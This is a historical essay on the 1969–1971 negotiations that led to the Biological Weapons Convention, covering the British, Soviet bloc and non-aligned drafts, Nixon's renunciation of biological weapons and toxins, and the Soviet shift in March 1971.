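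They also left out any means of investigating a violation. Hungary, Mongolia and Poland tried to fix this on 14 April 1970 with a working paper, CCD/285, which Winiewicz presented. It would let any party take a complaint and its evidence to the UN Security Council, and would require every party to cooperate with any investigation the Council ordered. Winiewicz confirmed that this could include an on-site inspection, and acknowledged that he had borrowed much of the procedure from the British draft. The British draft would have let the victim of an attack go to the Secretary-General, but CCD/285 sent every complaint to the Council, where a permanent member could use its veto. Winiewicz answered that nobody had yet devised a better system of security than the UN Charter.

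Leonard's main criticism was that nobody could tell what the treaty would prohibit. It banned "weapons" without defining them, so a state might be free to keep tanks of nerve agent as long as it did not load the agent into shells. Industry used chlorine and phosgene in large quantities, and at Ypres in the First World War the attackers had released chlorine from ordinary industrial containers. Roshchin had told the committee that all chemical weapons would "cease to exist". Leonard asked whether that included the tear gas that police used in more than sixty countries, and if not, who would decide how much a state could keep.

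He also objected that the United States would have no way to know whether the Soviet Union had destroyed its chemical stocks. A complaint to the Security Council would be little help, because a government might not learn that it had grounds for one until too late. He noted that the Soviet government had thought inspection necessary on other countries' territory in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An American working paper in 1971 illustrated the scale of the problem by noting that one per cent of the country's annual output of elemental phosphorus would be enough to make 10,000 tons of nerve agent, which could fill three million artillery rounds.

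The Soviet bloc replied that international control of either weapon was impractical because it would require inspectors in every pharmacy and garage. Britain had made a similar argument about microbiology laboratories. Roshchin accused the Americans of inconsistency. They accepted complaints to the Security Council as sufficient in the British draft but not in the joint draft, and they had halted their own production without asking for any verification.

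The American position was consistent if one accepted its premise that a hidden stock of biological weapons would give its owner little military advantage, while secretly kept nerve gas might give a decisive one on the battlefield. Weak verification was therefore tolerable for biological weapons but not for chemical ones. But the same premise supported the critics' fears. American delegates were telling the committee that chemical weapons had obvious military uses and mattered to national security, and SIPRI reports that some governments concluded the United States wanted separate treaties because it did not want to give up gas.

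The joint draft gave the Americans grounds for a similar suspicion. It could not take effect until all five permanent members of the Security Council had ratified it. France was boycotting the talks, and the government in Taiwan still held China's seat. The Soviet Union had set no such condition for the test ban or the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Leonard wondered how urgent the Soviets thought the problem was. SIPRI infers that the Soviet bloc was unwilling to give up its weapons, especially chemical ones, while France and China kept theirs.

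Roshchin admitted that the draft needed considerable work. In October 1970 its sponsors extended it to equipment and means of delivery and added a provision for a review conference after five years, but they still did not define a chemical weapon.

### Sweden's attempt to find common ground

Myrdal's Swedish delegation wanted a joint treaty but took the technical difficulties more seriously than the Soviet bloc did. In the spring of 1970 it examined which of the activities a treaty might cover needed separate rules for chemical and biological weapons. Development and testing did not, although inspectors might need different techniques. For production, the delegation found that the important division was between different kinds of chemicals. Nerve gases had no civilian use, so states could ban their production outright. They could do the same for toxins, and for biological agents with small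 exceptions for laboratory and protective work. Chemicals with ordinary industrial uses needed a conditional ban, under which governments would report production to an international agency.

The Swedish analysis was the most useful contribution to the debate because it directly addressed the Western argument about complexity. If only some chemicals were hard to regulate, that difficulty did not justify leaving out all of them. A joint ban on biological weapons and nerve agents would have followed naturally from this analysis. SIPRI records that somebody alluded to the idea in 1970 but that the committee never discussed it. But the analysis did not resolve the American objection that a state could secretly make nerve agents in plants that resembled civilian chemical plants.

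Sweden also opposed the British clause on use because it believed that a new ban covering only biological weapons might cast doubt on the Protocol's ban on gas. CBW Events' *March 2021 selections* (2021) recounts that on 9 March 1971 Myrdal asked the committee to drop the subject of use and to open the treaty with the Soviet bloc's undertaking on both weapons, adding a ban on transfers. A week later Sweden submitted a model agreement under which states would report any exceptional production of the most toxic substances, and an international agency might inspect if the quantity was large or if it suspected undeclared production. Britain replied that such a system would depend on unverified national reports.

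Other countries looked for a compromise over timing. In July 1970 Morocco suggested a single treaty banning both weapons. The biological ban would take effect at once, and the chemical ban would follow once negotiators had agreed on verification, which they would have a set period to do. The plan drew some interest in both East and West. It would have committed states to the principle of a chemical ban from the start, though they could still have delayed the ban itself by failing to agree on verification. Nepal preferred a biological treaty along British lines, with a moratorium on chemical weapons.

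### The non-aligned memorandum and resolution 2662

On 25 August 1970 the committee's twelve non-aligned members submitted a joint memorandum, CCD/310. They said it was essential that chemical and biological weapons "continue to be dealt with together in taking steps towards" their prohibition and elimination. They also said that verification should combine national and international measures.

Each superpower interpreted the memorandum to suit itself. Roshchin welcomed it as support for a single treaty and rebuked Leonard for ignoring it in a speech only two days after its submission. The Americans emphasised the word "steps" and argued that a biological treaty could be one step, provided that work on chemical weapons continued. Argentina, which had helped to write the memorandum, explained that it was not meant to endorse either view. The twelve had been able to agree on the wording, but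 it left open what the committee should draft.

The same ambiguity carried over to the General Assembly that autumn. Britain proposed a resolution asking the committee for effective measures without choosing between the plans, while Hungary, Mongolia and Poland proposed one calling for "joint and full prohibition". Neither side pressed its text to a vote, according to the UN General Assembly's *Question of Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons* (1970). The Assembly's disarmament committee instead approved a draft from the twelve non-aligned states and Tunisia, by 94 votes to none with three abstentions. The Assembly adopted it as resolution 2662 on 7 December 1970. The resolution took note of both rival drafts and commended the memorandum's approach, including the disputed phrase about taking steps.

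### The deadlock at the start of 1971

Nineteen of the committee's 26 members supported treating the two weapons together. Seven were Soviet bloc states that sponsored the joint treaty, and the other twelve were non-aligned states that had declared that the two weapons belonged together. France, which had left its seat empty, also preferred a comprehensive ban. The United States and some of its allies backed the British draft, which covered only biological weapons.

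The number of states that favored a joint treaty mattered little, because the negotiating body worked by consensus under two superpower chairmen. The United States had refused to treat the joint draft as a basis for negotiation, and a chemical ban would mean little if it didn't cover the American stockpile. The majority also disagreed about what a joint treaty should contain. Most non-aligned members wanted international verification of a chemical ban. The Soviet Union wanted governments to police their own industries, and regarded technical studies of verification as a way of avoiding a decision.

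Critics of the British draft asked for changes to its clauses on use and verification, but they objected mainly that it left out chemical weapons. Britain could not meet that objection without abandoning its plan for a separate treaty on biological weapons. The draft could not pass as long as the Soviet Union held the same objection.

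## The American renunciation of 1969 and the decision on toxins

The United States responded coolly to the British proposal in 1968, and by late 1969 only Canada had supported the draft treaty. On 25 November 1969, President Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for a treaty and endorsed the principles of the British draft. His officials had spent six months reviewing chemical and biological weapons, and most had concluded that biological weapons had little military use and that the United States should keep its chemical ones. They did not settle what to do about toxins until February 1970.

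### The review of 1969

Melvin Laird, Nixon's Secretary of Defense, asked for the review on 30 April 1969. He wrote to Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, that he was increasingly concerned about the country's chemical and biological programmes, its policy on them and its public position. He wanted the National Security Council to consider the matter immediately. Kissinger agreed, and on 28 May he issued National Security Study Memorandum 59 (NSSM 59), which ordered a study of the foreign threat, the possible uses of each weapon, testing and stockpiling, research, and arms control. *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014) reprints the order and minutes of the main meetings.

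Mauroni thinks the reasons for the review were mainly political. The use of tear gas in Vietnam had drawn criticism, sheep had died near the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, and the UN was discussing a ban. An accident that exposed soldiers on Okinawa to nerve agent added to the pressure. In August Laird's staff worked with Senator Thomas McIntyre on an amendment that restricted the transport and open-air testing of lethal chemical and biological agents and cut off money for new delivery systems.

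Laird supported the amendment but defended the chemical stockpile in the same statement. He argued that armies had used lethal gas only against enemies who could not immediately retaliate. He argued less strongly for biological deterrence, because a victim might not know where an attack had come from. That summer he told his staff to stop using the term "CBW", for chemical and biological warfare, because it lumped together two separate programmes. This instruction appears in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a collection of summaries of government papers.

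The Pentagon was slow to contribute to the study he had requested, so Kissinger extended the deadline from 5 September to 5 October. The interagency group finished its 47-page draft on 15 October. The Pentagon also gave contradictory advice. Laird's office recommended keeping only defensive biological research. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, told Laird on 17 October that they wanted to maintain offensive chemical and biological capabilities and opposed a no-first-use declaration. Yet the council's staff recorded that every agency supported one for lethal chemicals.

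In a study finished that summer, the president's science advisers had already recommended that the United States renounce offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it and destroy its stocks. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, endorsed these conclusions in a memorandum to Kissinger on 22 October, summarised in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001). DuBridge wanted the government to publicise the decision widely because he thought its unclear and inconsistent policy had left the public sceptical. Kissinger had also received studies from Matthew Meselson, a former Harvard colleague, arguing that biological weapons were very risky and of limited use.

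The staff of the National Security Council agreed that biological weapons had little military value. Retaliating with them would probably achieve no military objective, because a government would need time to recognise a biological attack and strike back, and the enemy's population would take more time to fall ill. In an all-out nuclear war, biological weapons would probably be redundant. Agents that sickened people without killing them seemed useful only for a first strike on an unprepared enemy that could not escalate.

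The weapons also needed constant replacement because the agents decayed. Renewing the stock of wheat rust, a crop disease, took 16 tons a year and cost $800,000. The government had stopped replenishing its stocks until the review was over.

The staff conceded that a secret biological attack could kill a large part of the American population. But the government probably could not identify the attacker, so it would have nobody to retaliate against. The staff thought public health measures and perhaps better warning devices would be more useful than a stockpile.

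### The Joint Chiefs' case for deterrence

At an interagency meeting on 30 October, Kissinger asked how the United States might use an incapacitating agent. Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, representing the Joint Chiefs, suggested an attack on an island. One of the agents in stock would cause a high fever within two to four days, and the illness would last a week or ten days. Kissinger asked whether it might kill people who were already weak, and Vannoy acknowledged that some children, old people and invalids might die.

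Vannoy's strategic argument was stronger. If a future treaty strictly limited nuclear weapons, he said, the United States might face a powerful Soviet biological force with nothing to match it. Nobody at the meeting could say how likely this was. The CIA's representative had information about Soviet exercises with chemical weapons but none about biological ones.

General Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued to the National Security Council on 18 November that the programme's main value was to deter a biological attack. It was cheap, at $7 million a year for agents and delivery systems. Nobody could easily verify what an enemy had. The plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could start production in 30 days, but reopening it after a closure would take two or three years. Wheeler warned that the United States would have to answer a biological attack with massive conventional force or nuclear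 weapons, and that a nuclear response risked further escalation.

DuBridge replied that the value of biological retaliation was unclear. An attack might take two weeks to cause illness, and the response might take another two. Scientists did not know how the diseases would spread or whether they would cause epidemics. DuBridge preferred to retaliate with chemical weapons, and he also thought this was better than going straight to nuclear weapons.

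Wheeler's figures weakened his argument. He measured the American biological stockpile in pounds, not tons, and Vannoy had said that the country had no militarily significant quantity of lethal agents. The council's staff noted that a full biological capability would require a larger programme. The Joint Chiefs were therefore defending a deterrent that the United States barely had. *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the programme as having just reached fruition after 25 years of work. This is compatible with Wheeler's account, because the Army could have mastered the technology without building large stocks.

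Mauroni objects that nuclear weapons were not an adequate substitute for biological weapons, because a president without biological weapons might have to choose between a nuclear response to a biological attack and a weaker one. The officials who wanted to keep chemical weapons used the same reasoning in the options paper of 10 November. They warned that relying on nuclear weapons alone would leave a president without a chemical response to a chemical attack.

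They had a good reason to treat the two kinds of weapons differently. Chemical retaliation would quickly force enemy troops to fight in masks and heavy protective clothing, just as the enemy's attack had forced American troops to do. Biological retaliation would have no comparable effect on the battle and might come weeks too late. Vannoy's worry about a world with few nuclear weapons was harder to answer, but such a world was not close in 1969.

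The Joint Chiefs also conceded easily. Later in the same council meeting, Wheeler said that the Chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones. He asked for a minimal programme of defensive research and development, which was close to what Laird wanted.

### Laird's case for separating the weapons

Laird had told Kissinger on 17 November that people could support biological research but nobody could support biological warfare. At the council the next day, he called chemical and biological weapons "entirely different subjects" and said it was a mistake to put them together. He argued that people who opposed biological warfare also turned against chemical warfare, and he feared that the country was about to lose chemical weapons, which he said it needed for deterrence. Nixon agreed that the government had mixed the two and should separate them.

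Britain publicly justified separation as the quickest way to make progress on disarmament, with chemical weapons to follow. Laird wanted separation partly because giving up biological weapons would help protect the chemical stockpile. Critics in Geneva suspected this American motive, and the minutes show they were partly right. But Laird also believed biological weapons were useless as a deterrent, which gave him a separate reason to give them up.

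Nixon's decisions of 25 November followed Laird's approach closely. Kissinger set them out in a directive, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (NSDM 35, 1969). Its first instruction abolished the term "Chemical and Biological Warfare". Officials were to refer instead to "The Chemical Warfare Program" and "The Biological Research Program".

The chemical programme would continue, to deter other countries from using chemical weapons and to retaliate if deterrence failed. Nixon reaffirmed that the United States would not use lethal chemicals first and extended the promise to incapacitating ones, but not to tear gas or herbicides. He would ask the Senate to approve the Geneva Protocol, but the Senate was slow to do so. Stockpiles overseas could stay, except on Okinawa.

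Nixon gave up every form of biological warfare, including retaliation. Research would continue only for defence, although scientists could study offensive uses of an agent when they needed to know what to defend against. At the meeting on 30 October, Kissinger had asked whether the British draft would allow such work, and Ronald Spiers of the State Department had said no. An outsider would struggle to tell this work from preparation for an attack. Vannoy had argued that the United States needed offensive weapons to test its defences, and several officials found it hard to separate defensive research from offensive research.

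The public explanation emphasised the danger of the weapons more than their lack of military value. Nixon (1969), in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, warned that biological warfare might cause global epidemics and harm future generations. A written statement added that the decision would not leave the country vulnerable to surprise, because the intelligence agencies would watch other states' programmes. However, the agencies had little ability to do so. A briefing paper for the council meeting described American knowledge of Soviet capabilities and intentions as "very limited", and in February 1971 the first annual review of the new policy still found intelligence on the Soviet and Chinese programmes inadequate.

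Nixon also saw a political opportunity. According to the diary of his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, quoted by Wampler, Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that President Johnson could not have achieved such arms control measures. Nixon thought this would give the liberals on his staff something to think about.

On 9 December Laird complained that government documents still contained the abbreviation CBW. He told other departments that it implied a relationship between chemical and biological warfare that did not exist, and that it was virtually impossible to imagine anyone planning to use both weapons together. Supporters of a joint treaty in Geneva claimed that an attacker could combine them. Laird's claim was more accurate about American strategy than about other countries' strategies, since he could not know how every other army might plan.

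The new terminology did not protect the chemical programme as well as Laird hoped. Mauroni concludes that Congress and others continued to treat chemical and biological weapons as one subject, which made it much harder for the military to modernise its chemical weapons. The administration still kept its existing chemical stockpile and a clear reason for having it.

### The problem of toxins

Nixon's announcement did not mention toxins. In December 1969 the *New York Times* reported that government agencies disagreed about whether his promise covered them. On 31 December Kissinger ordered another study, NSSM 85, and on 25 January 1970 the newspaper published details of the options.

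The UN experts had counted toxins as chemicals because toxins cannot reproduce. But the United States could produce toxins of military interest only by growing living organisms, so it would need much the same facilities as for biological weapons. Some toxins also caused what most people would call a disease, although it could not spread from person to person.

Officials had trouble explaining to Kissinger how to classify toxins at a meeting on 29 January 1970. Captain George Birdt of the State Department said that toxins were generally chemical in effect but produced biologically. Vincent McRae of the White House science office preferred the UN experts' test of whether an agent could reproduce itself, but later in the meeting he contradicted his own explanation by saying that some toxins could.

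The American stock of toxins was small. A memorandum of 18 December listed 23,000 cartridges containing lethal botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of an incapacitating toxin that causes food poisoning. The United States also held tiny research quantities of shellfish poison and snake venom. The cartridges were obsolete, and the military was already removing them.

Kissinger doubted that toxins would be much use in war. McRae told him that masks gave good protection against toxins, so toxins would work best in a surprise attack. But the United States had just promised not to use chemical weapons first, and an enemy who had already used toxins would presumably be wearing masks. Vannoy answered that a leaking mask was more dangerous with toxins than with some other chemicals, because a smaller dose could do harm. He thought that too little research had been done to rule toxins out and that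 they might prove to be the best weapons available.

The study group gave Nixon three options:

| Option | Supporters | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve the right to make and stockpile all toxins | The Joint Chiefs | The United States would be producing weapons by biological methods after renouncing biological warfare |
| Give up toxins from living organisms but reserve the right to make synthetic ones | Kissinger, DuBridge and Deputy Secretary of Defense David Packard | The synthetic product would be identical, so the difference would look like a loophole |
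| Give up all toxins | The State Department, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the U.S. Information Agency | The United States would be giving up one kind of chemical weapon while keeping the others |

McRae warned that keeping all toxins would get the United States back into biological production "by the back door". Frank Shakespeare, who ran the government's overseas information service, thought it would spoil the effect of Nixon's November announcement.

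Kissinger's preferred policy would have avoided this problem by classifying toxins by how they were made. Natural toxins would fall under the biological ban, and synthetic ones would count as chemical weapons. The United States could not yet make synthetic toxins for military use and would need at least three to five years to learn how. Kissinger saw no pressing need for them, but he did not want to abandon a new field before anyone knew where the research would lead.

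Kissinger was more worried about the precedent. If the United States gave up one chemical weapon made by chemical means, he told Nixon, people would ask why it should not give up all of them. At the January meeting he had said that officials would need to check whether every weapon in the chemical arsenal also occurred in nature. Laird had wanted a clear division between biological and chemical weapons so that opposition to biological weapons would not spread to chemical ones, and Kissinger feared that renouncing synthetic toxins would blur it.

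Gerard Smith, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, disagreed. He thought the United States could give up synthetic toxins and still insist on separate negotiations and on proper verification for chemical weapons. He and Elliot Richardson, the Under Secretary of State, also argued that keeping any toxins would weaken the effect of Nixon's announcement and make it harder to win support for the British draft. They thought the military need for toxins was too doubtful to justify keeping them.

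Their case was more persuasive. Kissinger's distinction would have been very hard to enforce, because a country could grow a toxin biologically and claim to have synthesised it. His own memorandum acknowledged the problem. Richard Pedersen of the State Department had also pointed out that the public thought of toxins as biological, whatever chemists called them. A government trying to reassure the public had little to gain from using a technicality to defend a weapon it did not have.

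Nixon chose to give up all toxins, against Kissinger's advice. His reasons are unclear. He initialled the memorandum in which Kissinger recommended keeping the option of making toxins by chemical synthesis, but somebody wrote "Option III", the number for complete renunciation, above his initials. The White House announced the decision on 14 February 1970. Kissinger confirmed in a directive of 20 February, NSDM 44, that the United States would not produce toxins for military operations, stockpile them or retaliate with them, however they were made. Defensive research could continue.

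Kissinger's fear did not come true in the short run. The United States kept its nerve gas and continued to oppose an unverified ban on chemical weapons. Laird told a congressional committee in 1970 that toxins properly belonged to chemical warfare, a view he said the State Department and the president's science adviser shared. The government had therefore given up weapons it classed as chemical along with its biological ones, because this made the biological ban more credible. Which weapons to ban together was a political choice, though scientists could explain their similarities and differences.

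The decision soon affected the treaty. According to Hansard, the wording on toxins that Britain accepted for its draft in April 1970 came from the American representative in Geneva.

### The destruction of the stocks

Laird sent Nixon a plan on 6 July 1970 for destroying all biological agents, toxins and associated weapons. The inventory included 220 pounds of anthrax. Laird also proposed cutting spending on biological research from about $20 million a year to $10 million. He proposed transferring the laboratories at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and the Pine Bluff production plant to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare.

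The military destroyed the stocks in 1971 and 1972. In 1971 the health department took over the biological plant at Pine Bluff for a new National Center for Toxicological Research. This made the renunciation harder to reverse, since Wheeler had estimated that reactivating a closed plant would take years.

In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church found that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept a store of biological agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax and some shellfish poison, in apparent violation of Nixon's orders to destroy them. The quantities were tiny compared with the military stockpile, but the discovery showed that even the American government had not fully verified its own disarmament.

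### The effect on the Geneva talks

The renunciation allowed the United States to support a biological treaty. Before the October meeting, Kissinger's advisers explained in the State Department's *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* that the United States could support the British draft only if it limited itself to defensive research, and would otherwise have to oppose it. The treaty was not their main reason for the decision, and Spiers told the meeting that it was not a high priority.

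American support was cautious at first. Kissinger advised Nixon to associate the United States with the British draft in principle, provided the arrangements for verification were satisfactory. Philip Farley of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told the council that it still had to consider inspection, complaints and aid to countries that claimed to have been attacked. But Britain now had the support of the United States, which had previously opposed a treaty without verification.

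Nixon's decision also gave other governments evidence that the United States, after 25 years of developing biological weapons, believed it could do without them, even for retaliation. This supported Britain's claim that states would find biological weapons easier to give up than chemical ones. The evidence would have carried less weight with a government that doubted the Americans had really stopped, as Wampler reports that Soviet officials did. By keeping the chemical stockpile, Nixon also confirmed that the United States valued chemical weapons.

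The drawback was that American negotiators could no longer offer to give up biological weapons in return for Soviet concessions, such as inspections. In the November options paper, American officials argued that giving up lethal chemical weapons unilaterally would remove "a major bargaining lever". They made no such argument for biological weapons, and listed reduced flexibility in arms control as a disadvantage of keeping a lethal biological capability. Kissinger later mentioned bargaining as a possible reason to keep toxins, but he did not rely on it when he recommended that the president keep the synthetic option.

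The United States probably could not have gained much by trading away its biological stockpile. The stockpile was small, the United States had little use for it, and the Soviet government had long resisted inspection on its territory. The United States might have gained more by offering to close Pine Bluff and open Fort Detrick if the Soviet Union did the same at its sites. The minutes contain no sign that anyone proposed this. Waiting for such an exchange would also have delayed American disarmament, perhaps indefinitely.

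Renouncing first also made verification less important to the United States. William Cargo of the State Department said at the October meeting that verification would be "less acute" if the United States limited itself to research. Pedersen agreed that after a unilateral decision the government could support a treaty for whatever benefits it brought. Once the United States had disarmed, a treaty would require it to give up little more, and any restraint by other countries would be a benefit. Kissinger wanted this included as an argument for the British draft.

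The argument made sense if the only danger was losing a military advantage. If biological retaliation was useless, the United States lost little by giving it up. But the council's staff had also warned that a secret attack could kill large numbers of Americans, and giving up the stockpile did not reduce that danger. Information about other countries' laboratories would still have been valuable, but Vannoy told the October meeting that without on-site inspection the United States had no way to determine whether another country could produce biological weapons.

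Inspection would have had drawbacks for the United States as well. Kissinger observed that only intrusive visits could show whether a plant was making biological weapons, and asked whether Americans would mind such visits at home. Spiers replied that there would be complications. Some officials warned Nixon that supporting the British draft might make it harder to oppose other unverifiable agreements. Laird's distinction between biological and chemical weapons offered a way around this difficulty, and American negotiators relied on it in Geneva in 1970 when they demanded stricter verification for chemical weapons.

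## The Soviet change of position in March 1971

On 30 March 1971 the Soviet Union and its allies gave the Geneva committee a draft treaty, CCD/325, that banned biological weapons and toxins and left chemical weapons for later. They had opposed separating the two for more than two and a half years. The deadlock ended because the committee's American and Soviet co-chairmen were now both willing to start with biological weapons. The Soviet government's reasons are harder to establish. Some explanations rely on American and UN papers from 1971, one on a newspaper, and others on hindsight, but none on internal Soviet records of the decision.

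### The weeks before the draft

Soviet policy seemed settled as the committee prepared to reconvene. On 20 February the *Washington Post* ran a Reuters report headlined "Soviets to Press for Gas Germs Ban", which appears in CBW Events' catalogue *USSR and the Biological Weapons Convention*.

The session opened three days later. In *Message From President Nixon to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament*, Nixon (1971) again asked for a biological treaty first. He wrote that contagious diseases now travelled so fast that a biological attack anywhere could endanger people in every country. He also promised to support "an unambiguous commitment" by all parties to negotiate further on chemical weapons. This partly met the demands of the critics, who wanted a ban on chemical weapons rather than more talks.

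The Soviet delegation began the session by repeating that biological and chemical weapons were inseparable and belonged in the joint treaty of 1969, according to *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff*, sent to Kissinger on 30 March. Guhin added that the Soviet delegate, Roshchin, had hinted that his government might move towards the American position when the United States ratified the Geneva Protocol. Guhin did not record when Roshchin said this, or in what words.

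Other delegations seem to have had little warning. On 9 March, Alva Myrdal of Sweden was still proposing that the treaty open with the Soviet bloc's wording on both biological and chemical weapons. *Germ warfare pact nearer* (1971), a Reuters dispatch from Geneva that August, printed in New Zealand by The Press, called the Soviet move "a sudden change in policy".

According to the annual report of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, Roshchin reaffirmed the need to eliminate both chemical and biological weapons and offered agreement on biological weapons and toxins as "a first possible step". He did not say that his government had been wrong.

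### CCD/325 and the British draft

The text, which the State Department's historians reprint in the Office of the Historian's *Draft Convention Submitted to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament* (1971), was largely the joint treaty with the chemical weapons taken out and toxins put in. The sponsors kept its clauses on national laws, consultation, a review conference after five years and not helping others to acquire the weapons. Even so, Guhin thought on first reading that it looked very similar to the British draft. Both gave states three months to destroy their stocks or divert them to peaceful uses. The main differences were these:

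| Subject | British draft of 1969 | Soviet bloc draft of 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| Use in war | Banned in all circumstances | No separate ban |
| Permitted agents | Types and quantities with an "independent peaceful justification" | Types and quantities "designed for the prevention of disease or for other peaceful purposes" |
| Research | Banned if aimed at producing prohibited agents | No provision |
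| Complaints | Victims of an attack to the UN Secretary-General, all other complaints to the Security Council | All complaints to the Security Council |
| Help for victims | "Appropriate assistance" from other parties | No provision |
| Chemical weapons | Further talks in good faith, at first only on constraints on use | Further talks in good faith on ending development, production and stockpiling |
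| Withdrawal | Three months' notice | No provision |

American officials considered the missing ban on use the most significant difference. Kissinger (1971), in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, told Nixon that the omission did not matter much, because a state that could not make or possess the weapons could not use them. The United States would ask only for a line in the preamble. Sweden also wanted to leave use to the Geneva Protocol, so Britain was fairly isolated on this point.

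The change to the complaints procedure had larger consequences. The Soviet bloc reused the procedure it had proposed in 1970 for the joint treaty, which let a permanent member of the Security Council veto any inquiry, even one that the victim of an attack had requested. The clause on assistance also disappeared. Zanders's *Meaning of Emergency Assistance* reports that it was restored only shortly before the negotiators finished.

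In other ways CCD/325 was better drafted than the joint treaty. Article I covered the agents themselves, which largely answered Leonard's objection that the joint treaty banned undefined "weapons". Article II, on destruction, still referred to "weapons" and equipment, so only Article I's ban on stockpiling would have covered stored agents. The sponsors also dropped their demand that all five permanent members of the Security Council ratify the treaty before it took effect. They now asked for ratification by the depositaries (the governments that would keep the treaty's official documents) and by some number of other states, which the draft left blank. France and China could presumably no longer delay the treaty by not ratifying it.

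More surprisingly, the sponsors declared in the preamble that they were now "convinced" that a biological agreement would make it easier to ban chemical weapons completely. Roshchin had argued nearly the opposite in September 1970, and nothing in the chemical talks since then had proved him wrong. The sponsors did try to keep up the pressure for a chemical ban by naming it in Article IX as the purpose of further talks and requiring the review conference to consider whether those talks were making progress.

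The sponsors also continued the dispute over tear gas. Article VIII described the Geneva Protocol as an instrument embodying "generally recognized rules of international law". Roshchin said in his speech, reproduced by CBW Events, that the sponsors interpreted those rules as the General Assembly had in resolution 2603 A, the December 1969 declaration that the United States had voted against. Britain objected in the committee on 6 April. Kissinger told Nixon that American negotiators would firmly reject any clause that implied a ban on tear gas and herbicides.

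### The reason the Soviet bloc gave

In a letter of 6 April to the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, an official at the United Nations Office at Geneva (1971) reported why the sponsors had accepted a biological treaty as a first step. They said that the West "simply" refused to ban chemical weapons at that time, and that a partial agreement was better than none. Lord Chalfont had made the same argument on Britain's behalf.

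This explanation has good documentary support, since it fits what Roshchin told the committee. But both records contain only what Soviet diplomats were willing to tell other people. The explanation also does not explain why the change came in March 1971, because the United States had refused to negotiate on the joint draft throughout 1970. The General Assembly's failure in December 1970 to choose between the rival drafts may have prompted the change. After that, Soviet officials had little reason to expect that another year of debate would force the United States to give way.

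### The Geneva Protocol as the expected return

Guhin told Kissinger that the Soviet government had apparently changed its position partly because it expected the United States to ratify the Geneva Protocol fairly soon. Nixon had sent the Protocol to the Senate in 1970, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had just held hearings on it.

The memorandum deserves weight because Guhin wrote it on the day of the Soviet move and knew about Roshchin's hint. American and British diplomats in Geneva had already formed the same opinion. They told the UN official that American ratification might give the Soviet Union a basis for retreating from its demand for a single treaty, and that a Senate delay would make this less likely. But Guhin was inferring a motive from a hint, and he seems to have known this, since he wrote "apparently" and "inter alia".

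Events soon counted against his view. The Senate hearings ended on Friday 26 March, amid reports that the committee might not send the Protocol to the full Senate for some time. The Soviet delegation handed over its draft anyway the following Monday. The UN official had told the American and British diplomats that he did not believe Soviet policy depended on the Senate at all, and he felt the draft had proved him right.

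The timing is weaker evidence than he thought. Nine governments sponsored CCD/325 and could hardly have agreed on a text over a weekend, so they must have made the decision while ratification still looked possible. The delay shows only that they were unwilling to cancel their plan when the prospect faded. They did not withdraw the draft later, either. In June, Guhin still worried in *Tear Gas and Herbicides Use in War and the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (1971) that staying outside the Protocol "might complicate" the biological talks. Later that summer, an interagency group found that the delay had not complicated them (Office of the Historian, *Report on the Geneva Protocol of 1925*, 1971).

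The Soviet Union also might not have valued ratification much on the terms Nixon was offering. His administration wanted to join the Protocol on the understanding that it did not cover tear gas or herbicides. A senior Soviet delegate had told the UN official that he would rather the Americans waited until they gave up this interpretation. Myrdal held the same view. When she put it to the twelve non-aligned members on 5 April, nobody disagreed, and several welcomed the Senate's delay.

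The same question held up the Protocol in the Senate. The State Department's congressional staff forecast that the Protocol would not win the two-thirds majority it needed with Nixon's interpretation attached. They thought it would probably also fail if senators added the opposite interpretation over the administration's objection, but would almost certainly pass if the administration agreed that the Protocol covered tear gas and herbicides. The administration did not agree, and the Protocol made no further progress during the biological negotiations.

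President Ford settled the dispute with a compromise at the end of 1974. Iklé explained it to him in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*. The United States would keep its interpretation of the Protocol but, as a matter of national policy, give up most first use of the disputed chemicals. Iklé presented the terms to the Senate committee that December in *Statement by the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*. American forces could still clear vegetation in and around their bases, and could use tear gas defensively to save lives, for example to rescue downed aircrews or control rioting prisoners of war.

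Guhin had expected the United States to ratify the Protocol soon, but it did so about four years later, in 1975. If the Soviet government made its concession in return for ratification, it waited a long time and did not get the legal interpretation it wanted.

### The Party Congress and the strategic arms talks

The Congress of the Soviet Communist Party opened in Moscow on 30 March, and disarmament was among its subjects. The next day the *Washington Post*, quoted by CBW Events, reported that the new policy "was clearly timed to coincide" with the Congress. This press interpretation is plausible. That spring the Soviet Union also proposed a broad disarmament programme, which its delegation outlined in Geneva. It called for treaties banning nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, an end to all nuclear tests, and nuclear-free zones. An offer that might lead to a treaty would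 have made the rest of the programme look more serious.

The Congress can explain why Roshchin spoke on that Tuesday rather than a few weeks earlier or later, but not why his offer covered only biological weapons. Soviet leaders could have marked the occasion with an offer on another subject, or by repeating their call for a ban on both chemical and biological weapons, which would have pleased the non-aligned states more.

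Détente, the easing of relations between the superpowers, is a broader explanation. The two governments were negotiating limits on strategic nuclear weapons, and Kissinger was also holding private talks with the Soviet ambassador. The contents list of the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976, Volume XIII, Soviet Union* describes these "backchannel" talks, from January to April 1971, as covering strategic arms, Berlin and a possible summit. If Soviet leaders wanted agreements on these subjects, they had a reason to settle the smaller dispute over biological weapons.

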